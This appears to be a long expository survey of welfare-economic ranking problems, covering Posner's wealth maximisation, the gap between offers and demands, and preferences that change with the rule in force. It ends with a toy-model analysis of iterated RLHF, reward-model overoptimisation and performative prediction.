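Both measures take full account of surplus, but neither can rank the two rules. Whichever rule is in force, equivalent variation favors switching to the other, while compensating variation favors keeping the current one. Posner's definition counts what people who lack a thing would offer for it and what people who have it would demand to give it up, so it corresponds to compensating variation and leads to lock-in. Hammond's fixed status quo would stop the switching, but the result would then depend on which status quo the analyst chose.

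Hammond adds that Posner seems to have thought his criterion was the same as the compensation test, although Posner's is somewhat subtler. The compensation test depends only on totals that society could redistribute, whereas the sum of willingness to pay depends on who actually has what. Accounting for the actual distribution does not prevent a contradiction in the case of Eve and Frank.

### Clean air and the choice between offers and demands

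A calculation of wealth can go wrong even if market prices don't change. In an example with one factory and one resident, the right to pollute is worth $100,000 a year to the factory. The resident would pay $60,000 a year for clean air if the factory had the right to pollute, but would demand $140,000 a year to give up clean air if she had the right to it.

| | If the factory holds the right | If the resident holds the right |
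|---|---|---|
| Value of polluting to the factory | $100,000 | $100,000 |
| Value of clean air to the resident | $60,000 | $140,000 |
| Assignment with the higher value | Factory | Resident |

Whether a court begins by assuming a right to pollute or a right to clean air, it concludes that the right it assumed is efficient.

The resident can demand more to accept pollution than she would pay to prevent it without being confused or bluffing. Suppose she has $105,000 a year, and her well-being is her money multiplied by the quality of the air, which is 3 when the factory pollutes and 7 when it does not. With dirty air and all her money, she scores 315,000. She would score the same with clean air and $45,000, so she would pay up to $60,000 for clean air. If she already has the right to clean air, she scores 735,000 with all her money. To reach that score in dirty air she would need $245,000,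 so she would demand at least $140,000 to accept the pollution. Her preferences are the same in both cases, but she is better off when she owns the right, and a better-off person puts a higher money value on clean air. Experiments have also found gaps between what people would pay and what they would accept, and Kennedy mentions psychological bias as a second possible cause.

The factory's figure stays at $100,000 because it is profit, which does not depend on who held the right first. The legal scholar Edwin Baker pointed out this asymmetry in *The Ideology of the Economic Analysis of Law* (1975). A court that asks what each side would offer for an unassigned right tends to favor businesses over people who want it for personal use, and the rich over the poor.

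If the right goes to whichever side would offer more for it, the factory always gets it, because it would pay $100,000 and the resident only $60,000. The resident always gets it if the test is who would demand more to give it up, since the resident would demand $140,000 and the factory $100,000. Either method ends the circularity, but the choice of method determines who gets the right. Kennedy argues that this freedom to choose lets liberal and conservative lawyers carry on their old disagreements in the language of efficiency, which was meant to settle them.

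Who holds the right at the start affects the result only if polluting is worth between $60,000 and $140,000 a year to the factory. At $200,000, allowing pollution would maximize wealth whoever held the right, and at $50,000, requiring clean air would. A judge can find out whether the initial assignment matters in a dispute by doing the calculation both ways. If the results differ, the judge can't decide the case by comparing wealth and needs some other reason.

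### Whether every set of rights has its own efficient result

A group of American institutionalists, economists who study economies through their laws, customs and organisations, turned such cases into a general claim about rights. Samuels (1974), in *The Coase Theorem and the Study of Law and Economics*, argued that rights determine people's incomes and the choices open to them, and therefore costs, prices and how an economy uses its resources. He concluded that "there is no unique relevant optimum", because a change in rights changes which use of resources is efficient.

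Medema, Mercuro and Samuels (1998), in *Institutional Law And Economics*, argue against Posner that because efficiency depends on rights, it is circular to maintain that efficiency alone can determine rights. They keep efficiency as one consideration among several. They also point out that maximising output first requires deciding what counts as output, and that maximising the value of goods to consumers, the profits of producers or the well-being of society as a whole may each require a different rule.

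The economist Daniel Bromley gave the clearest example of the argument in *Land and Water Problem*, a 1982 address to agricultural economists. A farmer's pesticide drifts and kills most of a neighbour's bees. If the law allows spraying and the beekeeper does not pay the farmer to stop, an economist may infer that spraying is efficient. If the law protects the bees and the farmer does not buy permission to spray, the same economist may infer that not spraying is efficient. Bromley argues that the lack of payment proves little, because the party without the right can offer only what it can afford and usually bears most of the cost of arranging a deal.

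Bargaining costs are a weaker objection to Posner than limited means. Suppose the beekeeper values the bees at $110 whoever holds the right, spraying is worth $100 to the farmer, and a deal would cost $20 to arrange. If the law allows spraying, the beekeeper can offer only $90 after that cost, and the spraying goes on. An economist who judged efficiency by whether a deal was made would call this efficient. Posner's judge would not, because the judge asks what would happen if bargaining were free, and the beekeeper would then pay up to $110 to stop spraying worth $100. But imagining free bargaining does not make the beekeeper any richer, so it does not solve the problem of limited means.

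Bromley adds that there can be "no scientific basis" for comparing the use of resources under two different sets of institutions. He made this argument against a proposal to transfer public grazing land in the American West to private owners. Some economists supported such transfers by calculating the present value of the land's output under each form of ownership and recommending the form with the higher value.

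Bromley's conclusion is too strong. It holds when the two arrangements benefit different people and their ranking depends on which arrangement is used to measure it. But the ranking can stay the same even if each arrangement has its own prices, as when polluting is worth $200,000 to the factory. And if one arrangement leaves everybody better off, people can prefer it without using prices.

Samuels overreaches in a similar way about the common law, the rules that judges have made. Posner had argued that these rules tend to be efficient. Samuels answered that any set of rights would have led to some wealth-maximising result, so the theory "explains everything and nothing". That would be true if people could always trade their rights, but in the cement-plant case they cannot. Suppose the residents would pay 10 for clean air and demand 12 to give it up, while the plants value production at 20.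 A ban that no one can bargain around gives up production worth 20 for clean air worth 10 or 12, so it is the worse result whichever party's rights are used to measure value. Posner's theory at least implies that judges do not tend to choose rules that fail by every available measure, as this one does.

### Deciding one rule at a time

In Posner's account, a judge improves one rule while holding all others constant. Kennedy's most original argument is that a long series of such decisions, each correct when made, will produce a body of law that depends on the order in which the cases arose.

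For example, suppose that polluting in the clean-air case is instead worth $150,000 a year to the factory, more than the resident would demand. Pollution is then efficient whoever holds the right. But the court must still choose between letting the factory pollute without paying and ordering it to pay the resident damages of $140,000 a year. The factory operates in both cases, so efficiency gives the court no reason to prefer either.

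Next, the resident sues a workshop that values making noise at $60,000 a year. Suppose she would pay up to a third of her money for quiet, and would accept noise only if paid at least half as much as she already has. If the court awarded no damages in the first case, she has $105,000. Quiet is then worth $35,000 to her if she has to buy it and $52,500 if she already has a right to it, both less than the noise is worth to the workshop. If the court did award damages, she has $245,000, and quiet is worth about $82,000 or $122,500 to her, both more than the noise is worth to the workshop.

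The second case has no ambiguity about whether to use offers or demands. But its efficient answer depends on a choice in the first case that efficiency did not determine. If the noise case had come first, while the resident still had only $105,000, the court would have allowed the noise. It might later award her damages for the pollution, but it would not readily reopen the noise case, because courts treat overruling their own decisions as exceptional.

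Legislators might try to avoid this by working out all the efficient rules together and enacting them as a code. Kennedy replies that there would be many such codes, because the bargains people would make if bargaining were free, and the rules that follow from them, depend on what each person owns at the start. He cites Baker for the view that only political and moral argument can settle that initial ownership. This is Coleman's first objection applied to the whole of private law. It doesn't show how much the codes would differ. If the wealth effects were small, the codes might differ only in a few close cases.

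In *Duncan's Do Nots*, Markovits (1984) responded to Kennedy on the use of cost-benefit analysis to settle legal entitlements. Kennedy recalls that after the early 1980s legal economists stopped discussing such questions and went on applying the method to dozens of particular rules. He concedes that his side's critique had no effect on their practice.

### What survives when the rule is small

Posner replied that critics exaggerated the argument about prices. He gave no figures, as Hammond complained, but the liability example allows a rough calculation of how much the size of the change matters.

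In that example the quantity of one good fell by 60%, and prices under the old rule overstated the value of the new bundle by 45%. If the quantity fell by 10%, and the consumer got enough of the other good to be equally well off, the overstatement would be about 0.6%. For a 1% fall, it would be about 0.005%. The error shrinks much faster than the change that causes it, and the figures for Eve and Frank are the same. Coleman's second objection therefore matters for a rule that changes quantities by 1% only if the two options are almost exactly tied. A new standard of care for delivery vans would probably have an effect about that small, but a switch to strict liability for all transport might have a larger one.

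The clean-air problem also shrinks as the right becomes less important to the person who might hold it, whatever its importance to the economy. If clean air raised the resident's well-being by only 1%, she would pay about $1,040 for it and demand $1,050 to give it up. The starting point would then decide the case only if the value of polluting fell within that $10 gap. A ruling about a single factory leaves market prices unchanged but may still be worth more than a year's income to the family next door, so Posner's reply about prices does not address such a case. His reply also would not help if the gap between offers and demands were partly psychological, because that kind of gap might persist even when little is at stake.

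Rights over one's own body and labour are large by either measure. They make up most of what a poor person owns, and changing them generally would alter wages and prices everywhere. Both of Coleman's objections and the problem of offers and demands apply to them.

Posner eventually abandoned much of this position. In *The Problems of Jurisprudence* (1990) he described wealth maximisation as an incomplete guide to social action because it does not acceptably explain how a society should distribute rights. He still recommended it to judges in ordinary common-law cases on practical grounds, including their limited ability to redistribute wealth. This position avoids Coleman's first objection, since basic rights are now assigned on some other basis. But ordinary common law includes nuisance law, which covers fumes and noise, so his recommendation still applies to disputes like the one between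 the factory and the resident.

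## Theories of choice when a rule changes what people want

The disputes over accident law and pollution rested on the assumption that people want the same things whichever rule is in force, but some rules change what people want. The economist von Weizsäcker (2013), in *Freedom, Wealth and Adaptive Preferences*, compares judging an economy by preferences it has shaped to measuring a table with a rod whose length depends on the table. He thinks economists kept assuming that preferences are fixed because they saw no other way to judge an economy by what its members want.

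Suppose a city can afford only one transport network, either roads or public transport. Residents will come to enjoy driving if the city builds roads, and reading on the way to work if it builds public transport. For simplicity, suppose also that all residents have the same tastes at any one time.

| | Tastes formed under roads | Tastes formed under public transport |
|---|---|---|
| Score of roads | 10 | 6 |
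| Score of public transport | 7 | 9 |

Each network scores best under the preferences it produces, so this is a case of lock-in. Scores can be compared only within a column. The example is close to one in Mattauch and Hepburn (2016), *Climate policy when preferences are endogenous*, where a planner must design a new urban district knowing that the design will influence how its inhabitants like to travel.

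### Why a fixed utility function no longer helps

Fixing the reference prices made rankings consistent because each person's preferences stayed the same, and for a single person any fixed prices would have given the same ranking. Suppose the city freezes fares, fuel prices and incomes, and a point on either scale is worth $100 a year to a resident. Replacing the roads with public transport is then like losing $300 a year if the resident's tastes were formed under roads, but like gaining $300 a year if they were formed under public transport. The expenditure function e(p, u) cannot determine which figure is right, because it presupposes a single function that gives a person's well-being for each bundle of goods, and here there is one for each set of tastes.

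People sometimes change their minds about a policy because they have learned more about it, while their tastes stay the same. For example, residents may oppose a rail line because they expect it to be slow. If it turns out to be fast, their later opinion is better informed, and the city has good reason to use it. *Endogenous preferences, environmental economics, and welfare* (*Politics, Philosophy & Economics*, 2026) offers a way to distinguish such learning from a change in taste. If people's preferences would revert each time the government reversed the rule, new information cannot explain the change, because people do not forget what they learned when a rule is repealed.

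The economist Gary Becker proposed a larger utility function, whose inputs include a person's past experience as well as present consumption. This function never changes, because a change of taste is only a change in one of its inputs. To compare the two cities, it would have to rank driving for someone used to driving against taking the train for someone used to trains, but people usually choose with the habits they already have. In *A Quiet Revolution in Welfare Economics*, Albert and Hahnel describe the economist Robert Pollak's conclusion that a welfare comparison needs this larger ranking but that nothing people buy can reveal it. They think Pollak gave up too soon, because people often foresee how a choice will change them. Someone who moves to a city with trains, expecting to grow fond of them, reveals something about the larger ranking, though how much depends on how well that person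 can imagine the result.

### Earlier tastes, later tastes, or both

An analyst who surveys residents today uses their tastes from before the change. This respects the people who will vote on the network and start paying for it. But it favors whichever kind of transport the city already has, whether roads or public transport. It also leaves out anyone who has no tastes yet. Mattauch and Hepburn point out that climate policy works over decades or centuries, and that nobody can find out how people not yet born would want their preferences to be shaped.

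The legal scholar Gregory Crespi argues that cost-benefit analysis should generally use the tastes people will have after the change. If those tastes take time to settle, he would value each consequence by the tastes people hold when it occurs. This approach is appealing because it relies on the tastes of the people who will live with the change.

Suppose a network lasts 30 years and tastes take five years to adapt, all at once, and ignore discounting. Replacing roads with public transport costs each resident 5 × $300 = $1,500 while the old tastes last. It then brings 25 × $300 = $7,500, for a net gain of $6,000. But replacing public transport with roads brings exactly the same gain, because residents miss the trains for five years and then enjoy 25 years of driving. Earlier tastes would keep whichever network the city has. Later tastes would have it rebuild the network every 30 years, each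 time with a paper gain of $6,000 a head. (If people instead grew tired of whatever they had, it would be the other way round: earlier tastes would produce the switching and later tastes the lock-in.)

Judging a change by people's later tastes also makes it too easy to justify, since a city could defend any network with a campaign that taught people to like it. Pollak had a similar worry about the claim that competitive markets give people what they want. If tastes are pliable enough, he wrote, this may be true only because "people come to want what they get".

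A more cautious city would make only changes that residents approve of both before and after their tastes adapt. In the example, no change in either direction qualifies, so the city keeps the network it has, much as Ada and Ben kept their law under Scitovsky's double test. If public transport scored 11 instead of 7 among people used to roads, it would win by both sets of tastes, and the requirement would settle the choice.

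The 2026 article reaches a similar position by treating someone whose valuations vary with the rule as having one vague preference that covers a range, rather than two exact preferences that alternate. It adapts a framework that the economists Bernheim and Rangel designed for people whose choices are not fully coherent. An analyst discards choices that rest on mistakes, then takes the range of valuations in the remaining choices. In one example, Simon would sell his football tickets for €20 when he is thinking about his career and for €30 when he is thinking about the match. Tickets that cost €10 would therefore benefit him under either valuation.

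The range stays the same when the rule changes, provided the analyst has included the tastes formed under every rule on offer. But it often gives no answer. For the city, public transport is worth between −$300 and +$300 a year to each resident. The same problem arises in the article's example of a law that would allow only energy-efficient appliances, where buyers have an even chance of gaining €1,500 or losing €1,000. The appliance is worth −€250 if losses weigh twice as much as gains, but +€250 if the law makes the gamble seem normal, so that losses and gains weigh the same.

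### Reaching public transport by small steps

Approval by both sets of tastes would be more useful if the city could change in stages. Von Weizsäcker, who began work on this in 1971, calls a series of changes an improvement sequence if people at each stage, with the tastes they formed there, prefer the next stage. He assumes people would choose such a sequence over staying where they are, even knowing that their tastes will change on the way, as long as they don't expect it to lead back to the start.

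In *The Welfare Economics of Adaptive Preferences* (2005), von Weizsäcker calls preferences adaptive if anyone who would choose a change before getting used to it would also choose it afterwards. For example, someone with adaptive preferences who lives in Berlin but would rather live in Paris still prefers Paris after moving there. Fixed preferences are a special case. He contrasts adaptive preferences with the "anti-adaptive" preferences of people who value change for its own sake, and who can feel better off after each step in a series of changes that returns them to where they started.

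If preferences are adaptive, people prefer every step in an improvement sequence by both their earlier and later tastes. Suppose the city could also build a mix of the two networks. The table shows two ways residents might rank the three options, from best to worst.

| Tastes formed under | Orderly case | Circular case |
|---|---|---|
| Roads | Mix, roads, public transport | Mix, roads, public transport |
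| Mix | Public transport, mix, roads | Public transport, mix, roads |
| Public transport | Public transport, mix, roads | Roads, public transport, mix |

In the orderly case, residents used to roads would refuse public transport but accept the mix. Once they are used to the mix, they want public transport, and once they have public transport, they want to keep it. No improvement sequence leads back to roads, so von Weizsäcker would rank public transport above roads, even though residents used to roads would refuse it if offered it directly.

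In the circular case, the residents go from roads to the mix, from the mix to public transport, and from public transport back to roads. They approve of each step both before and after they get used to it. Von Weizsäcker constructed this pattern, with options A, B and C, to show that adaptive preferences alone do not prevent circles. It also shows that requiring approval by both sets of tastes can still lead to a circle among three options, as Gorman had shown for the double compensation test.

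Circles become impossible if the options are bundles of goods whose quantities can vary smoothly and preferences satisfy some further conditions:

- **Continuity:** a small enough change in the quantities or the tastes never reverses a definite preference.
- **Non-satiation:** people prefer a bundle with more of everything.
- **Regularity:** an indifference curve joins the bundles that a person likes equally. If two different sets of tastes have curves through the same bundle, the curves are either identical or meet only there.
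- **No necessary detours:** with more than two goods, if people can get from x to z by way of y, they can also get there by way of some blend of x and z.

Von Weizsäcker (2014) summarises the result in *Adaptive Preferences and Institutional Stability* by saying that improvement sequences never go in circles if and only if preferences are adaptive. The full proof is long, but a stronger assumption gives a short one. Suppose satisfaction can be measured on a single scale, and people get the most out of any bundle once they are used to it. When they move to a bundle they prefer, their satisfaction rises at once. As they get used to the new bundle, it rises again or at least doesn't fall. Each step therefore leaves them more satisfied than before, so they can never return to where they started.

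The converse needs the further assumption that what people end up buying on a given budget does not depend on their initial tastes. Von Weizsäcker proves that if this holds and there are no circles, a fixed ranking underlies the changing tastes. It ranks one bundle above another exactly when an improvement sequence leads from the second to the first. He concludes that cost-benefit analysis of individual projects remains valid when tastes change, as long as those tastes are adaptive.

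The extra assumption excludes the city's problem without solving it. When there are two possible networks and nothing between them, the one residents end up with depends entirely on where they began. Transport networks often lack intermediate options, because a half-built tunnel can't carry passengers. Von Weizsäcker acknowledges that in such cases people may settle on something that is best only among nearby options, and leaves many of the resulting welfare questions open.

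Even where the ranking exists, it may not measure welfare. In Pollak's objection, which Albert and Hahnel retell, a non-smoker would refuse three packs of cigarettes a day but accept half a pack. Once used to half a pack, she accepts a whole one, and so on up to three. Every step is an improvement by von Weizsäcker's definition. Pollak thought this showed only that the smoker did not understand how habits form. The same doubt applies to a city that ends up with public transport, or with roads, through stages that somebody else arranged.

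### Putting satisfaction on one scale

The city could also compare how satisfied people would be with each network once they were used to it. Roads would score 10 and public transport 9, so the city would choose roads whichever network it started with, and there would be neither lock-in nor switching. But the two scores come from separate scales. Doubling the scores for people used to public transport, from 6 and 9 to 12 and 18, would describe their choices equally well, and public transport would then score higher, by 18 to 10.

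Harsanyi's *Welfare economics of variable tastes* (1953) was among the first papers in the economics journals to address changing tastes. Harsanyi later proposed a method for comparing the welfare of different people that would also work for one person with two sets of tastes. To judge another person's situation, you imagine being in it with that person's tastes, not your own. Harsanyi thought such judgements could be more than guesswork because people's basic psychology is much the same after allowing for differences in upbringing and experience.

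A resident could ask whether she would rather be a driver who loves driving or a passenger who loves trains. This is a sensible question, and people ask similar ones about careers and marriages. But it provides an independent standard for comparing the two transport networks only if residents of both cities would give the same answer. A lifelong driver may find it hard to imagine how much someone who loves trains enjoys a train journey. If so, the existing transport network has influenced her comparison as well.

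### Preferences about preferences

People who enjoy driving may still wish they enjoyed the train. The economist Herbert Gintis made such wishes part of a theory of welfare in a 1969 thesis and a 1974 article on the economics of education. In the passages Albert and Hahnel quote, he distinguishes three orderings. One reflects what people choose with the information they have, and another what they would choose after trying every option. The broadest also covers the tastes they would like to acquire. Someone might want to care more about poetry because it costs little and those who love it seem to gain a great deal.

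Gintis aimed this at the standard defence of markets, that they supply goods in the proportions people want. A close fit between goods and wants is much weaker evidence in a market's favour if the wants adjusted to the goods rather than the goods to the wants. He argued that when economic institutions have prepared people to take part in them, judging the institutions by those people's preferences makes "an arbitrary cut in a system of causal linkages".

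If residents would rather be people who like trains, whichever network they grew up with, the city can build public transport from either starting point. If drivers are glad to be drivers and passengers are glad to be passengers, their preferences about what to prefer also favor the network they already have, and the city is locked in again. Von Weizsäcker objects that theories of this kind usually assume fixed preferences about preferences, which brings back the assumption they were meant to replace.

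Gintis thought people could be mistaken in their wishes about their own tastes. Nobody can know beforehand how having new tastes will feel, and he allowed that psychological testing might one day identify a person's goals for self-development better than the person could, at least in some cases. Albert and Hahnel resist this suggestion because they think people have a right to choose what kind of people to become.

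Mattauch and Hepburn find the method impractical for climate policy. Residents may have no view about which tastes they would like to have, or may not realise that the choice of network will affect their tastes. Mattauch and Hepburn are more hopeful about what they call fundamental preferences, such as the desires for comfort, reliability and privacy. A taste for driving would then be a superficial preference, a way of getting these things in a city with roads, and the city could ask which network provides them better. But they concede that this leaves many details of a transport system undecided. Fundamental preferences, such as people's willingness to take risks, may also change over a century, they note.

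### Happiness and other outside standards

A city could ignore preferences and choose the network that makes people happier. It would then treat a change in taste as one more effect to forecast, like noise and accidents. If surveys showed average life satisfaction of 7.2 out of 10 under roads and 7.5 under public transport, the city would build public transport from either starting point.

Mattauch and Hepburn regard standards of this kind as among the more promising for choices that shape preferences, though not wholly satisfactory. One familiar objection is that people legitimately want things other than happiness. Another is that people get used to hardship, so a badly deprived population may report that it is content. A rule can then raise its score by lowering what people expect, which partly brings back the original problem. This objection is weaker for choices between two decent transport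 systems than for rules that keep people poor. A practical problem is that nobody can forecast what will make people happy in 80 years.

They are less enthusiastic about the economist Amartya Sen's capability approach, which assesses what people are able to do and be. A transport network might let people reach a hospital within half an hour, or live without a car. These are facts about the network rather than about anyone's tastes, but someone must still decide how much each ability counts. If the residents decide, the assessment depends on their tastes again, and an official who decides for them can again be accused of paternalism.

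The 2026 article gives outside evidence a smaller role. It treats preferences as strong evidence of what is good for people, but not as what makes it good. When the range of preferences contains both positive and negative values, as it does for the city, other evidence about welfare can be used to decide. This avoids overruling residents who would agree whatever their tastes. The article also rejects the popular alternative of trusting whichever preference fits best with a person's other attitudes. That may work for deciding where to place cakes in a cafeteria, because moving a cake does not change anyone's plan to run a marathon. But a new transport network may change how much people value speed or enjoy being outdoors, which would leave no settled set of attitudes to compare with.

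The choice of standard affects estimates of the cost of preventing climate change. Mattauch and Hepburn argue that if public policy leads people to prefer low-carbon goods, cutting emissions costs less, and models with fixed tastes recommend cuts that are too small. Part of this fall in cost does not depend on any welfare measure, because if fewer people want to drive, a smaller carbon tax will achieve the same reduction. But the loss people suffer from giving up driving falls only if it is measured by their later tastes, and is still $300 a year by their earlier ones. The argument for deeper cuts therefore depends partly on which tastes the analyst uses.

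### Sugden's criterion of wider opportunity

The economist Robert Sugden rejects the search for a person's true preferences, which he thinks relies on an imaginary rational agent inside each of us. Under his opportunity criterion, having more options is good for people, whatever they turn out to want. If they choose one thing this year and another next year, he sees no need for an analyst to decide which choice was right.

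If a city with roads adds a railway, and everyone can still make every old journey at the old price, the criterion ranks the change as an improvement. It does so under either set of tastes, and tastes formed later can't change the ranking. But a city that can afford only one network has to remove some options to provide others. With a railway instead of roads, drivers lose the freedom to leave at any hour with a full boot, and people who cannot drive gain the freedom to travel alone. Neither set of options contains the other, so the criterion cannot rank them. Counting the options would not help much, since ten similar bus routes may be worth less than one road to the coast, and any weights that reflected this would have to come from somebody's preferences.

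### One person choosing for a later self

Philosophers have studied the same problem for a single person. Suppose Nadia must choose between a car and a rail pass, and her tastes will adapt to whichever she buys. If she buys the car, she will come to score the car at 10 and the pass at 7. If she buys the pass, she will come to score the car at 6 and the pass at 9.

Richard Jeffrey introduced ratifiable decisions in the 1983 edition of *The Logic of Decision*. A decision is ratifiable if no other option looks better to you once you suppose that the decision is final. Ratifiability has the same form as self-endorsement, although Jeffrey was concerned with choices that give people new evidence about the world, not new tastes. Both of Nadia's options are ratifiable. In Jeffrey's problems only the probabilities change, so someone with two ratifiable options could compare their expected values on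 one scale. Nadia has two scales, so she needs a further assumption to make that comparison.

Krister Bykvist discusses a person who will wish to be single if married, and married if single. Nadia would be in this position if she always preferred what she lacked. Suppose owning the car led her to score the car at 7 and the pass at 10, while owning the pass led her to score the pass at 6 and the car at 9. If the right choice is the one favored by the tastes she ends up with, whichever she buys will have been wrong, whereas with her original scores it will have been right. This theory of right choice violates what Bykvist calls normative invariance, the principle that whether an act is right must not depend on whether the person does it. Nadia also cannot use the theory to decide, because she would need to know what she was going to buy to find out what she ought to buy.

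Bykvist's solution is to disregard how people would feel about lives they never lead. This excludes the score Nadia would give the pass as a driver and the score she would give the car as a rail passenger. She compares the score she would give the car if she owned it with the score she would give the pass if she owned that. Neither score depends on what she actually does, so the verdict is invariant. But the comparison needs a common scale, as Harsanyi's did.

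In *Choosing for Changing Selves* (2019), Richard Pettigrew treats a person's past, present and future selves somewhat like members of a group, and takes a weighted average of their scores. This too requires a common scale. Suppose Nadia drives now, and gives her present tastes a weight of w and her later tastes a weight of 1 − w. Buying another car scores 10, since both selves are drivers. The rail pass scores 7w + 9(1 − w), which is always lower, so she stays with the car. If she instead takes the train now, another pass scores 9 and the car scores 6w + 10(1 − w). She stays with the pass if w is above a quarter, and buys the car if it is below.

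The table gives each theory's advice on both versions of Nadia's problem, assuming her scores share a common scale where the theory needs one.

| | Both options endorse themselves | Neither option endorses itself |
|---|---|---|
| Jeffrey's ratifiability | Either will do | Neither will do |
| Bykvist's comparison | Car, by 10 to 9 | Car, by 7 to 6 |
| Pettigrew's average, equal weights | Keep what she has now | Switch, whichever she has now |

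With equal weights, Pettigrew's average reproduces lock-in and endless switching, because Nadia's present tastes count and they come from her last purchase. Reducing their weight makes her starting point matter less, and at a weight of zero Pettigrew's advice matches Bykvist's. Pettigrew leaves people considerable freedom to choose the weights, which seems reasonable when the selves all belong to Nadia. In the city, many of the later tastes will belong to other people, and the weights determine how far today's residents may choose for them.

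## Theory of reward models retrained on the outputs they score

Each round of iterated RLHF changes both the policy's replies and the reward model that scores them. A loop simple enough to work out by hand shows most of what can happen.

### A loop with one number

Suppose a single number y, such as the amount of detail, describes a policy's replies, and the true quality of a reply is 6y − y². Quality rises from 0 at y = 0 to a peak of 9 at y = 3, then falls back to 0 at y = 6.

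The reward model can only fit straight lines. In each round, raters judge replies close to the current y, and the reward model learns the tangent to the quality curve at that point, which has slope 6 − 2y. Training then changes y by h(6 − 2y), where h is the training strength.

At y = 0 the line has a slope of 6. If developers never retrained the reward model, the policy would keep adding detail and its score would rise without limit, while true quality fell after y = 3. This is overoptimisation. Retraining prevents it if h is small enough:

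| Output y | h = 0.25 | h = 1 | h = 1.25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Round 1 | 1.5 | 6 | 7.5 |
| Round 2 | 2.25 | 0 | −3.75 |
| Round 3 | 2.625 | 6 | 13.125 |
| Later rounds | Approaches 3 | Alternates between 0 and 6 | Swings ever wider |

Each round multiplies the distance between y and 3 by 1 − 2h, so the loop reaches the best output only if h is between 0 and 1. At h = 1 it switches between outputs 0 and 6, like the valley's council. The line fitted at either output gives the other a score of 36, although the true quality of both is 0. Here, though, the switching is plainly an error, and training with a smaller positive h removes it.

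Retraining cannot remove an error that raters repeat in every round. Suppose they overvalue detail by 4y, so that their ratings follow 10y − y². With h = 0.25, the output goes from 0 to 2.5, 3.75 and 4.375, and settles at 5, where ratings peak at 25. True quality rises to 8.75 after the first round and then falls toward 5, below its maximum of 9, while ratings rise in every round. The loop is stable and the reward model correctly predicts ratings around the current output, so nothing inside the loop reveals the error.

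Reading the replies may also change what raters want. Since 6y − y² equals 9 − (y − 3)², the raters' ideal amount of detail, m, starts at 3. Suppose that in each round, reading the replies moves m halfway to y, while training moves y halfway to m, as it does when h = 0.25. The two then meet at their midpoint after one round, which is 1.5 if y starts at 0 and 6.5 if y starts at 10. In both cases, raters now give the replies 9, the highest possible rating. By the raters' original ideal, the replies would be worth 6.75 in the first case and −3.25 in the second.

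Every output is self-endorsing once the raters have adapted to it, so this is lock-in. How much the starting output matters depends on how fast the raters move relative to the policy. If training closes a fraction a of the gap between y and m in each round and the raters close a fraction b, with a + b below 2, y and m converge to (b × first y + a × first m) / (a + b). If y starts at 0 and the raters move a tenth as fast as the policy, they end up at about 2.7, close to their original 3.

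### Stable models and best models

In *Performative Prediction* (2020), Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues study the general case of a predictive model whose use changes what it predicts. If a bank's model rates an applicant as risky, the bank charges more interest, which makes default more likely. Developers usually respond to such shifts by retraining the model.

Let E(s | r) be the average error of model s on the data that arise while model r is in use. Perdomo and colleagues define two properties:

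- **Performatively stable:** E(r | r) ≤ E(s | r) for every s. Retraining on the data that r produces gives r again.
- **Performatively optimal:** E(r | r) ≤ E(s | s) for every s. No other model would have a lower error on the data it produced itself.

Stability is the same idea as self-endorsement, except that models are compared by their prediction errors instead of by scores. Optimality compares the error each model makes on the data it produces itself. A comparison of this kind would be meaningless for the valley's two laws, because V(A | A) and V(B | B) come from different standards. It is legitimate here because prediction errors share a scale, though it can still favor an unattractive model.

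Perdomo and colleagues illustrate the difference with a biased coin, and their example can be adapted to loans. Suppose half of a bank's applicants are in a risky group and half are in a safe group. If the bank made no forecasts, 70% of the risky group and 30% of the safe group would default. The bank's forecast for each group moves that group's default rate further from 50%, by a fifth of the distance between the forecast and 50%.

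| | Forecast for risky group | Actual rate | Forecast for safe group | Actual rate | Mean squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable model | 75% | 75% | 25% | 25% | 0.1875 |
| Optimal model | 83.3% | 76.7% | 16.7% | 23.3% | 0.1833 |

The stable model's forecasts come true. The optimal model's forecasts are exaggerated, but they have a lower error because the exaggeration makes the outcomes easier to predict. The exaggeration also causes more defaults in the risky group.

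Retraining converges to a single stable model if ε < γ/β. Here γ is the minimum upward curvature of the error as the model's settings change, β is the most the error's slope can change per unit of change in the settings or the data, and ε is the most the data can shift per unit of change in the model. Each round then multiplies the distance from the stable model by at most εβ/γ, which is less than 1. If a reward model tries to match raters' ideal output and its error is the squared distance from that ideal, β equals γ, so retraining converges if changing the output by one unit moves the ideal by less than one unit.

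Each of these conditions is necessary. Perdomo and colleagues give the example of an event that happens only if the forecast is below 0.5. No forecast is stable, and retraining alternates forever between 0 and 1. *Local and Global Stability in Performative Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a solution that Farina and Perdomo found in 2026, in which a mixture of models can approach stability however sharply the data respond. In the example, alternating evenly between forecasts of 0.5 and 0.49 makes the event happen half the time, and the best single forecast for the resulting data is 0.5. The mixture is therefore almost stable, but it predicts the event no better than a coin toss.

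A stable model is close to an optimal one when the data respond weakly to the model (small ε). Perdomo and colleagues prove that the distance between the two is at most 2Lε/γ, where L bounds how fast the error changes with the data. *Outside the Echo Chamber* (Miller, Perdomo and Zrnic, 2021) shows that with a stronger response, when ε is between γ/(2β) and γ/β, retraining can converge to the worst available model.

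An invented music service shows how. Listeners whose taste for complex music has strength z value a piece of complexity s at 2zs − s², so they most enjoy a piece with s = z. Their taste settles at three-quarters of the complexity they usually hear. If the service starts at 8, their taste is 6 and they value the music at 32. The service retrains and offers 6, which they value at 36. Their taste then falls to 4.5, which lowers the value to 18, and retraining brings it back up only to 20.25. Every retraining gives the listeners what they now prefer, yet complexity and enjoyment both dwindle to nothing. (Comparing 36 with 0 assumes, as Harsanyi's method did, that enjoyment under different tastes has a common scale.)

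The same gap exists in reinforcement learning when the policy in use changes the environment and the rewards. According to *Achieve Performatively Optimal Policy for Performative Reinforcement Learning* (2025), earlier methods all retrained towards stable policies, which are not necessarily the best.

### A reward model of the wrong shape

The one-number loop needed retraining because its reward model could represent only straight lines, while true quality followed a curve. If the reward model could have represented parabolas, accurate judgements of any three different outputs would have determined the whole curve, and developers could have trained the policy once. Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025) argue in *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that real reward models are generally limited like the straight-line model, because no setting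 of the model reproduces human judgement exactly.

The argument assumes that developers have unlimited data. Raters compare replies from the starting policy, and as the comparisons accumulate, the reward model's parameters converge to the setting that best approximates human judgement of those replies. Training then changes the policy. A different setting would usually be more accurate for the new replies, but further comparisons of old replies only bring the model closer to the old setting. After the first update, the direction of training is therefore generally wrong, and the process may never reach the best policy. In statistical terms, RLHF is inconsistent, meaning that more data of the same kind do not remove the error.

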